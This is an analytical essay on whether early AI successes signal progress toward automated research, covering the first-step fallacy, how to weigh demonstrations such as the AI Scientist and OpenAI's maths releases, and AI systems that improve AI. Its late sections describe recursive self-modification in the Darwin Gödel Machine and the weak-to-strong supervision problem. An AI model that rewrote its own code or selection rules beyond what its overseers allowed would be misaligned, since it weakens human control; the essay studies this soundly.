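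Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that even a small success counts as a step only if there is reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. His main example was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT cut sentences into pieces at words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and tried to form equations that it could solve. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently. It interpreted "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow called the program a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that it "understands English". But STUDENT worked because every problem had to produce a set of solvable equations, which removed most of the ambiguity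 that makes ordinary English hard. Extending the program to ordinary English would have meant giving up that requirement.

Dreyfus later described the fallacy as the belief that all work on AI lies on a single continuum ending in true machine intelligence, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this definition and lists belief in a continuum between narrow and general intelligence as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She notes that people called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 steps towards general intelligence. She also repeats a remark by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In her account, researchers kept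 failing to foresee that common sense would be the obstacle.

The mistake is easy to make because the same inference works well when applied to people. The roboticist Brooks (2017) gives the example of someone who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer these questions. Current models can, but the reasoning behind the example still holds. We infer a person's general competence from one performance because we know which abilities go together in people. A mathematician who proves a hard theorem, for example, can usually explain why it matters and suggest a sensible next problem. A machine's proof is evidence of those further abilities only if they also go together in machines.

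### What the objection proves

Applied to research, the objection runs as follows:

1. A system has done one research task, or a crude version of it.
2. The task may have had a feature that made it feasible and that much other research lacks, such as a fixed score or a small set of possible answers.
3. If so, the same methods could succeed at this task and never manage the rest.
4. The success by itself does not show whether the task had such a feature.
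5. So the success by itself does not show that these methods lead to full research automation.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest. It gives no reason to think that the methods will fall short, and it does not concern other methods at all. Nor does it make an early success worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the success = odds before × (chance of the success if the path reaches the goal ÷ chance of the success if the path is a dead end)

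Suppose someone gives a method a 20 per cent chance of leading to full automation, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a method that gets there would produce the early success 90 per cent of the time, and a dead end would produce it 60 per cent of the time. The success then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but as long as dead ends often begin well too, one success should change opinion only a little.

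Critics who use the objection have often claimed more than it proves. Bar-Hillel called the complete automation of translation "wholly utopian". He thought that computers could not conceivably have anything like a translator's background knowledge, and he regarded talk of translation by learning machines as premature at best. Machines that learn from large amounts of text now translate well, and Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for computers. Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of the 1950s had reached an impasse and that only a radical change of approach was likely to end it, but he was wrong to call the goal utopian.

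A present-day version also goes too far. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, an online lesson about language models, Bergstrom and West define the fallacy as the idea that surprising recent progress makes greater progress in the near future inevitable. They open with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. They are right that recent progress doesn't make further progress inevitable. But they also claim that language models have fundamental limits, because training data leaves out rare events and because models trained on other models' output degrade like a photocopy of a photocopy. Those claims need separate evidence. One excuse they ridicule is that language models cannot do mathematics or write good scientific papers *yet*. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, and machine-written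 papers have passed blind peer review. Degradation from training on model output is also less serious where a proof checker or other automatic verifier can discard bad output before anyone trains on it.

### Papert on stagnation

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers for this kind of overreach. He criticized the claim that AI had early successes and then stagnated, which Dreyfus used as evidence that some kinds of thinking are beyond any digital computer. Papert does not discuss the first-step fallacy by name.

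Papert asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress, and found no answer. Dreyfus wrote about computer chess as if nothing had happened since 1960, when a child beat a program that still had bugs. While one of his papers was in press, a machine beat Dreyfus. Papert also objected to yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess. Some computers play chess to some degree, so he thought it more useful to ask how well a computer of a given size can play. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Above all, when a particular algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. Papert complained that he collected the technical difficulties Simon and Newell had reported in their own programs and declared them obstacles for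 every possible program.

Papert also had an explanation for the apparent stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counts only finished machines will think that such a field has stopped progressing when it is maturing.

Papert was right about chess, since much faster computers eventually beat the world champion. But decades of improvement at chess did not enable chess programs to translate or do science. Papert showed that Dreyfus had no good evidence of a barrier, but not that progress on separate tasks adds up to progress towards general ability. His comparison with aviation also assumes that AI researchers already had the equivalent of a working aircraft.

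### Systems that do many tasks

Critics of Mitchell can reply, as Papert could not, that a language model can do many tasks nobody programmed into it, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Richard Ngo (2021), in a forum comment on her paper, called it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning, a model's ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. Ngo granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little. He also used against Mitchell her own point that chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines although people find them hard. He argued that the same might be true of mathematics and physics, and it has since proved true of a good part of mathematics.

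Another forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that some narrow successes make a whole class of problems solvable. DeepMind, for instance, moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of video games without being given their rules.

Transfer of this kind is much stronger evidence than one success, because a method that depended on a peculiarity of its first task would rarely work on others. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that transferring what a machine has learned to new situations was an unsolved problem. That claim is harder to defend now for models that write software, prove theorems and summarise legal documents, although they transfer some abilities far better than others.

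A measured trend over many tasks, such as a lengthening time horizon, is also better evidence than a single result. With the numbers used above, five successes would raise the probability from 20 to about 65 per cent if each were independent evidence. But if all five tasks were feasible because they had a fixed score, the last four successes would add almost nothing. A trend built from varied tasks therefore deserves more weight than an equally steep one built from similar tasks.

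Trends can also stop. When Brooks ran a large laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing about $400 had. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Customers had stopped paying for more storage once a device could hold their whole music collection. Brooks argued that there is even less reason to expect AI progress to follow a regular curve, because it depends on isolated advances that nobody can schedule. The iPod example shows that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, but not that the causes of recent AI progress are about to stop.

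### Abilities that fit no single scale

The review of Mitchell's paper guesses that GPT-3 had 1 per cent of general intelligence and a chess program a thousandth of a per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such figure is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments and no single correct way to weight them, so one reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56 and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

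On this argument, enthusiasts cannot infer broad, humanlike ability from a high score on an IQ test or any other small set of tasks, and sceptics cannot treat a strange failure at an easy task as proof that a system lacks broad ability, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. The argument supports Mitchell's criticism of the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, but it also undermines the sceptics' view that machines are near the bottom of that continuum, with most of it still ahead. A system could surpass every researcher at proofs and programming while remaining poor at choosing questions. Averaging these abilities would not show how close it was to full research automation, so someone would have to examine each part of the research cycle.

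Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale throws away a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Their argument is weaker if the abilities that research needs tend to rise together in AI models, because a test of one would then reveal more about the others. Anthropic's hope that research taste will arrive as other abilities have depends on such a correlation.

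### Telling a first step from a dead end

People on both sides of the dispute in the 1960s suggested what to look for. Minsky proposed asking of any program how it could extend to larger domains. Dreyfus asked whether the store of facts in one language program would grow in proportion to the number of new words or exponentially. After his chess game, Bar-Hillel remarked that the one who had learned from the program's failures was Greenblatt. Their suggestions lead to three observations that would favour a first step over a dead end:

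- *Transfer to new tasks.* The same system succeeds at tasks that lack whatever made the first one easy, without rules or training designed for each of them.
- *Falling human help.* People do less work per result even as the results become harder. The count has to include choosing the problem, preparing the input, repairing failures and picking out the good output.
- *Gains that persist with scale.* More data, more computing power and longer problems keep bringing improvement at a bearable cost. AM shows the opposite pattern, since its success rate fell as its definitions grew longer.

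A system should show all three, because any one of them can mislead on its own. For example, chess programs improved with faster hardware for decades, but their abilities didn't transfer to anything else.

STUDENT fails the test. It depended on the constraints of algebra, Bobrow had written its rules by hand, and according to Dreyfus, no more general version had appeared five years later. Language models since GPT-3 do well on transfer and on gains with scale, but their record on independence from human help is mixed. They finish much longer pieces of work alone, but people still choose most of the questions and decide which answers matter.

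## What a single impressive result establishes

Anyone who asks whether a success is a first step or a dead end is assuming that the announcement described it accurately. That assumption is the first premise of the argument for full research automation, and testing it often requires facts that the announcement leaves out.

### Five questions to ask of a demonstration

1. *How many attempts lie behind it?* A system that succeeds on every second attempt and one that succeeds on every five-hundredth can produce the same headline.
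2. *What did people contribute?* They may have chosen the problem, written the starting code, thrown away poor output or edited the text.
3. *Who judged the result, and against what bar?* A proof checker gives stronger evidence than a hurried reviewer, and acceptance means less at a venue that takes most submissions.
4. *Was the answer already available?* If someone had published a solution, the system may have found it in its training data or on the web. It has then shown skill at searching, not at solving.
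5. *What did it cost?* The useful figure is the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failures.

The cost of a result depends on how many attempts were made. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-standing problems and put the cost of the computation at roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is right and every attempt cost $2,000, the ten solutions cost $1 million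 in total, or $100,000 each.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist is the best-known attempt to automate the whole research cycle in one system. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at British and Canadian institutions. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe it in the journal *Nature*. They chose machine learning as its field because the experiments usually run entirely on a computer. A user names a subfield, and the system then goes through four phases:

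1. It builds up an archive of research ideas. Each has a title, a reason why the idea is interesting and a plan for experiments. The system searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes and runs the code for the experiments, plots the results, and takes notes after each experiment as a scientist would in a laboratory journal.
3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It searches for related papers over 20 rounds and writes down a reason for each citation.
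4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, reviews the finished paper.

A preprint of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), describes the system's two modes, which differ mainly in how much code people supply. In the template-based mode, people provide a working program that trains a small model by a standard method, for example a text generator trained on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on this program and rates each for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then runs up to five planned experiments in order. If the code crashes, a coding assistant receives the error message and tries up to four times to repair the program.

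In the template-free mode, the system starts from a proposal resembling a paper's abstract and writes its own code. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes or changes components one at a time to see which matter. Within each of these stages, it searches a tree of experiments, where each node is a program and its results. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots. It develops several nodes at once, sometimes choosing a buggy one to repair and otherwise preferring the one a language model rates most promising. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. One experiment may take up to an hour, and a whole run takes from several hours to more than 15.

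The system did a much wider range of work than the discovery programs of the 1970s, and no person wrote any of the code or text in a given paper. But people designed the sequence of stages, the rules for ending each stage and the prompts, and listed ten example datasets for the system to draw on.

### One acceptance out of three

The team tested the template-free mode by submitting three of the manuscripts it generated to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards. This one accepted 70 per cent of submissions, against 32 per cent for the main conference. It covered the limitations of deep learning, including failed ideas. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not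 which ones.

One manuscript, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team had decided beforehand to withdraw every machine-written paper after review. The other two manuscripts did not reach the threshold. The team's researchers also read all three and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

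If each of the three manuscripts independently had the same chance *p* of passing, all three would fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, and at least one would pass with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance that one manuscript passes | Chance that at least one of three passes | Chance that exactly one of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 19% |
| 30% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 27% | 24% |

A system as good as the workshop's average author would almost certainly get at least one of three papers accepted, but a system whose papers nearly always fail would also do so about a quarter of the time. The headline that a machine-written paper passed peer review is therefore consistent with either system. The full result of one pass and two failures is slightly more informative. It is most likely if the pass rate is near one in three, but it is only about twice as likely at 30 per cent as at 10 or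 70 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

Even this interval describes only manuscripts that people had selected. At every stage, the team chose the most promising output, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it, and whether the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues report that three team members read and validated many generated papers to make the selection. Lu and colleagues reply that without filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. They are right that filtering did not produce the successful paper, but it did change the success rate that an outsider would infer. If each unfiltered paper has a 10 per cent chance of passing, ten submissions will produce at least one acceptance 65 per cent of the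 time.

The acceptance therefore establishes that, by early 2025, a largely automatic system could write at least one paper that met a workshop's standard. It does not show how often the system does so, and it gives no evidence that the system could meet the main conference's standard. Lu and colleagues list common faults in the system's papers, including undeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

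### Zochi and the noise in conference review

Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi produced a paper accepted into the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. This answers the objection that machine-written papers pass only at workshops. However, the human contribution is harder to separate from the system's. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the system ran the research itself, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers, and those replies can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

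Whether Zochi's paper counts as machine-written depends on how one treats this help. *The AI Scientist* (July 2026), a summary from the Vector Institute, stated that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard for a main conference. One of the designers of the AI Scientist system is on the institute's faculty. The statement is consistent with Intology's report only if it excludes papers that people helped to prepare or defend.

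An acceptance would be only moderate evidence even if no person had helped produce the paper, because conference reviewers often disagree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Conferences now receive so many submissions that they often assign papers to reviewers who specialise in other topics. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

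The figures that Lu and colleagues take from the 2021 experiment show roughly how strongly an acceptance indicates that a paper is good. If one treats the first committee's decisions as correct, the second accepted 48 per cent of the good papers and 17 per cent of the bad ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 48 ÷ 17, or about 2.8. A paper that had a 30 per cent chance of being good beforehand has about a 55 per cent chance afterwards. The second committee also rejected more than half of the good papers, so the two rejections at the ICLR workshop are weak evidence that those manuscripts were bad, although the team's own reading also suggested that they were.

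The evidence that the AI Scientist is improving has the same problem. The team had the Automated Reviewer score papers written with a succession of language models and found that newer models produced better ones. The Automated Reviewer combines five reviews by a language model into one decision. On ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected) was 66 per cent, the same as the human committees'. But the human committees rejected 83 per cent of the bad papers and accepted only 48 per cent of the good ones, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 83 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected. An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer therefore multiplies the odds that ICLR accepted the paper by only about 1.6.

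Averaging over many papers removes some of this noise, so the upward trend is probably real. But the team validated the Automated Reviewer on papers written by people. If newer models mainly write more polished prose, a lenient reviewer might score their papers higher even if the research is no better.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. They covered 372 problems in many areas. They differ as evidence from the AI Scientist's three manuscripts because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, and because computers could check many of the proofs.

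*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems tried. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs because a single case is enough. An AI-compiled ranking placed 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

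A 6 or 9 per cent success rate on problems that specialists had failed to solve is extraordinary, but it depends on which problems went into the 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that the October figure is lower than the 45 per cent OpenAI had announced earlier. The difference would show a decline only if both sets of problems were equally difficult. A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems, and can get more impressive successes by trying more hard ones.

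People contributed little to most of the papers after selecting the problem. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The two exceptions to the standard procedure were a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, where a person also edited the paper for readability, and a case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had asked the AI companies it advises to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

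About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, explains how to read such code. A successful check guarantees the theorem as written in the code, so a reader has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper. As an example, the post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for natural numbers a, b and c and any exponent n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. No proof of it could pass the check. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than the one in the paper would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass.

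For most of the 290 results that came with Lean code, a computer had checked the main result, but for about 38 the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its code proves a corollary from the same paper. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement too.

The errors have appeared in the papers without code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on the same construction. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A 62-page proof about equations with fractional solutions relies on two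 other new results from the same release. A reader should not count papers linked in this way as separate successes, because one mistake can invalidate several of them.

### When a low success rate matters

A model that fails on nine problems out of ten can still be very useful to mathematicians, while a scientific assistant with the same record might be worthless. The difference lies in the cost and reliability of checking. If an attempt costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, and a fraction *h* of attempts succeed, then

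cost per confirmed success = (*g* + *c*) ÷ *h*

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's release cost between $100 and $1,000. Suppose each attempt costs $500, whether it succeeds or not, and 9.3 per cent succeed. If a computer checks each attempt for $10, a confirmed success costs about $5,500. If an expert spends a week checking each attempt, at $4,000, a confirmed success costs about $48,000, most of which pays the expert to read failed attempts. Expert time is also harder to increase than computer time.

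Unreliable checking does more damage than expensive checking. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 93 are right. A proof checker accepts exactly those 93. A referee who recognises every right answer but misses one error in ten also accepts about 91 wrong answers, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. If 900 of the answers had been right, the same referee would have accepted only 10 wrong ones. A low success rate therefore calls for a much stricter check, but strict checks are often unavailable outside mathematics and programming. For example, an error in the design of an experiment may come to light only when someone repeats the experiment.

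These numbers apply to a system that presents every attempt as a success. A system that could reliably recognise its own failures would spare people most of the work, but that ability also needs testing. OpenAI's model had such a test in February 2026, when it attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without experts. The company first thought that six of its proofs were probably right. After experts commented, it put the number at five or more and accepted that one proof it had been confident about was wrong, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Its researchers had also given the model limited help, sometimes prompting it to refine or clarify an argument.

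Three members of the AI Scientist's team read many of its papers to find three worth submitting, doing the checking that a proof checker does in mathematics. Estimates of how much labour such a system saves should subtract that reading time, which is likely to grow with the number of papers the system writes.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

A result can be correct, cheap to produce and achieved without human help and still not be a discovery. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online archive of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in a social media post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* gives the number as ten. Within days Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions that others had already published.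 The archive had listed the problems as open because Bloom didn't know of those papers.

The model was still useful for finding existing solutions, which can lie in obscure journals or in papers about something else. A mathematician who doesn't know that a problem has been solved may waste months on it. But the episode supported only the claim that AI can assist researchers, not the announcement's suggestion that it could solve open problems.

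Prior availability is hard to rule out, because nobody can search everything a model has read in training. It is also a matter of degree. A model may find a published theorem that nearly solves the problem and add a short final step, which makes the result new but shows much less than the problem statement suggests. First Proof avoided the worst of this by using problems from its organisers' own research whose solutions they had not published. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that none of the problems had ever appeared on the internet. The set was also fixed in advance, so anyone could see how many attempts had failed. Five or more correct proofs out of ten such problems are in some respects clearer evidence than a longer list of successes compiled by a company itself.

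### Results that understate ability

All five questions can also reveal when a demonstration understates a system's ability. A failure shows that one model, with one scaffold and one budget, did not do the task under the test conditions. Sceptics who infer that AI cannot do the task make the same kind of mistake as enthusiasts who infer too much from a success.

A model that could have fixed its own program will fail if its scaffold gives it no error message or stops after the first crash. Repeating the test with a different scaffold can help show whether the scaffold caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues did this in their study of open-ended research, using a second model in its developer's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original scaffold caused the failures, though the researchers repeated only one of their two cases.

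Budgets matter because present systems can use extra computing time to try more approaches. The Automated Reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system could explore more experiments. In OpenAI's release, the theorem about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than the usual three hours. If so, a test that stopped every attempt after three hours would have missed one of the most important results in the release. Most evaluations set tight limits on time and money because they have to run hundreds of tasks.

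Published evidence also goes out of date quickly. The AI Scientist's manuscripts were reviewed for a workshop held in April 2025, but the *Nature* article appeared in March 2026, so a reader who took it as a report on current systems would have been judging models about a year old. The Erdős episode became outdated even faster. In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about a question Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time there was no existing solution to find, and Bloom co-authored a paper verifying the result. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was a general-purpose one that OpenAI had tried on a collection of Erdős problems. Someone who concluded in October that such models could only look up answers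 would have read the evidence correctly, but by May that conclusion no longer held.

The Vector Institute calls today's AI Scientist "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the system's best output but not its reliability. One of the three manuscripts was acceptable, which shows that the system can write such a paper, and a better model may write better ones. But the other two failed even after people had selected them.

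## AI systems that improve AI systems against a fixed score

In much of AI R&D, an automatic verifier can separate good results from bad ones, which the AI Scientist's team did by reading papers. An agent can therefore fail hundreds of times and waste little except computing time. Most recent results that people describe as AI improving AI depend on this kind of automatic checking.

### The propose-and-score loop

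The systems differ in detail, but nearly all of them run some version of this loop:

```
best = starting program                  # people supply it
while budget remains:                    # people set the budget
    candidate = agent's change to best   # the agent's own work
    run candidate
    s = score(candidate, test data)      # people fix the score and the data
    if s > score of best:                # people fix the rule for keeping
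        best = candidate
return best
```

An agent may read papers, guess why training is slow, write several hundred lines of code and repair the code when it crashes. But people set the objective, the test data, the search procedure and the budget. More elaborate systems keep many versions of the code instead of only the best one, or run several agents in parallel, and people usually design those arrangements too.

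Eurisko ran this kind of loop on its fleets of spaceships. Language models have made the method far more powerful because they can make sensible changes to long programs. The loop is recursive self-improvement only if the improved program proposes the next change, and in most of the cases below it does not.

### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, made the method widely known. A language model proposes changes to a population of programs, an automatic evaluator scores each new program, and an evolutionary search builds on the better ones. According to Kirgis and colleagues, AlphaEvolve improved results on mathematical and computing tasks. It also sped up some low-level code for AI chips.

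In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a minimal version of the loop in a program called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs a short training session, and keeps the edit if the result is better. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, training became 11 per cent faster.

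The test on the larger model is the most informative part of this result. Training varies a little from run to run, so a useless change sometimes looks helpful. If that happened 3 per cent of the time, 700 useless changes would yield about 21 apparent improvements, as many as the agent found. But changes that only looked helpful by chance would probably not have sped up the larger model.

The gains were small, about half a per cent per change. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a public project for training small models quickly. The agent adapted and tested these ideas itself, trying changes to the model's architecture as well as its settings. This round cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 1.8 hours to 1.65 hours.

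### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Karpathy's agent improved a small model that had no part in proposing the next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine is different because it modifies the agent that does the modifying. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice nobody can find such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test:

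1. Pick a parent from an archive of coding agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and propose one new feature for itself.
3. Have it write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 if it looks like one of the best.
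5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. This was about the same score as that of the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The techniques the agents learned included viewing files by line number and making several attempts at a task, then having a model choose the best.

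Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This comparison is the study's best evidence for a real feedback effect, since agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. A version without the archive, in which only the latest agent could produce offspring, also did worse. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score, and a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line at the first drop.

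The improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent's improvements transferred less well to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent.

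The feedback affected only the scaffold. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might rewrite their own training programs, but leave this for later because training a model is expensive. Even without model training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

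### PostTrainBench and the training of small models

A model learns most of what it knows in its first and longest stage of training, which produces a *base model* that continues text but follows instructions poorly. *Post-training* then turns it into a usable assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this second stage on their own. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, web access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. It received no starting code or training data. The study paired four base models with seven benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

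In one of the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write short programs. The agent collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the run timed out after nearly six hours with only 38 per cent of them processed. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the examples to 20,000 and began again. It then worked out why the evaluation program failed to load the trained model, and raised the score from 0 to 37 per cent. The calls to the language model cost $4.62.

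On a weighted average of the seven benchmarks, the base models scored 7.5 per cent, the best agent's models 23.2 per cent, and the versions post-trained by the models' own developers 51.1 per cent. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, thus achieved 36 per cent of the developers' improvement over the base models. Some of the agent's gain came from teaching the models to answer in the expected form. One base model scored 8.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 per cent, and the base models averaged 18.1 per cent when the researchers included a few worked examples in the question.

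Agents did beat the developers at some narrow tasks. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's version scored 67 per cent. But Google had to produce a model that could also chat, reason and refuse harmful requests, whereas the agent's model only had to do well on the test.

The agents' scores were rising quickly. A model from September 2025 scored 9.9 per cent, one from November scored 17.1, and Clark gives 25 to 28 per cent for the leaders in April 2026. More recent models have probably done better. Clark describes the April figures as about half of the human improvement, which is slightly generous, since the agents' gains over the base models' score were between 40 and 47 per cent of the human gain.

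### Nine agents and the weak-to-strong problem

Post-training a small model is routine work for an AI company. In 2026 a group at Anthropic gave agents a problem that researchers had not solved: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small, weak model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The student learns from the teacher's answers, many of which are wrong, and the aim is for it to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

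PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student that reaches 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

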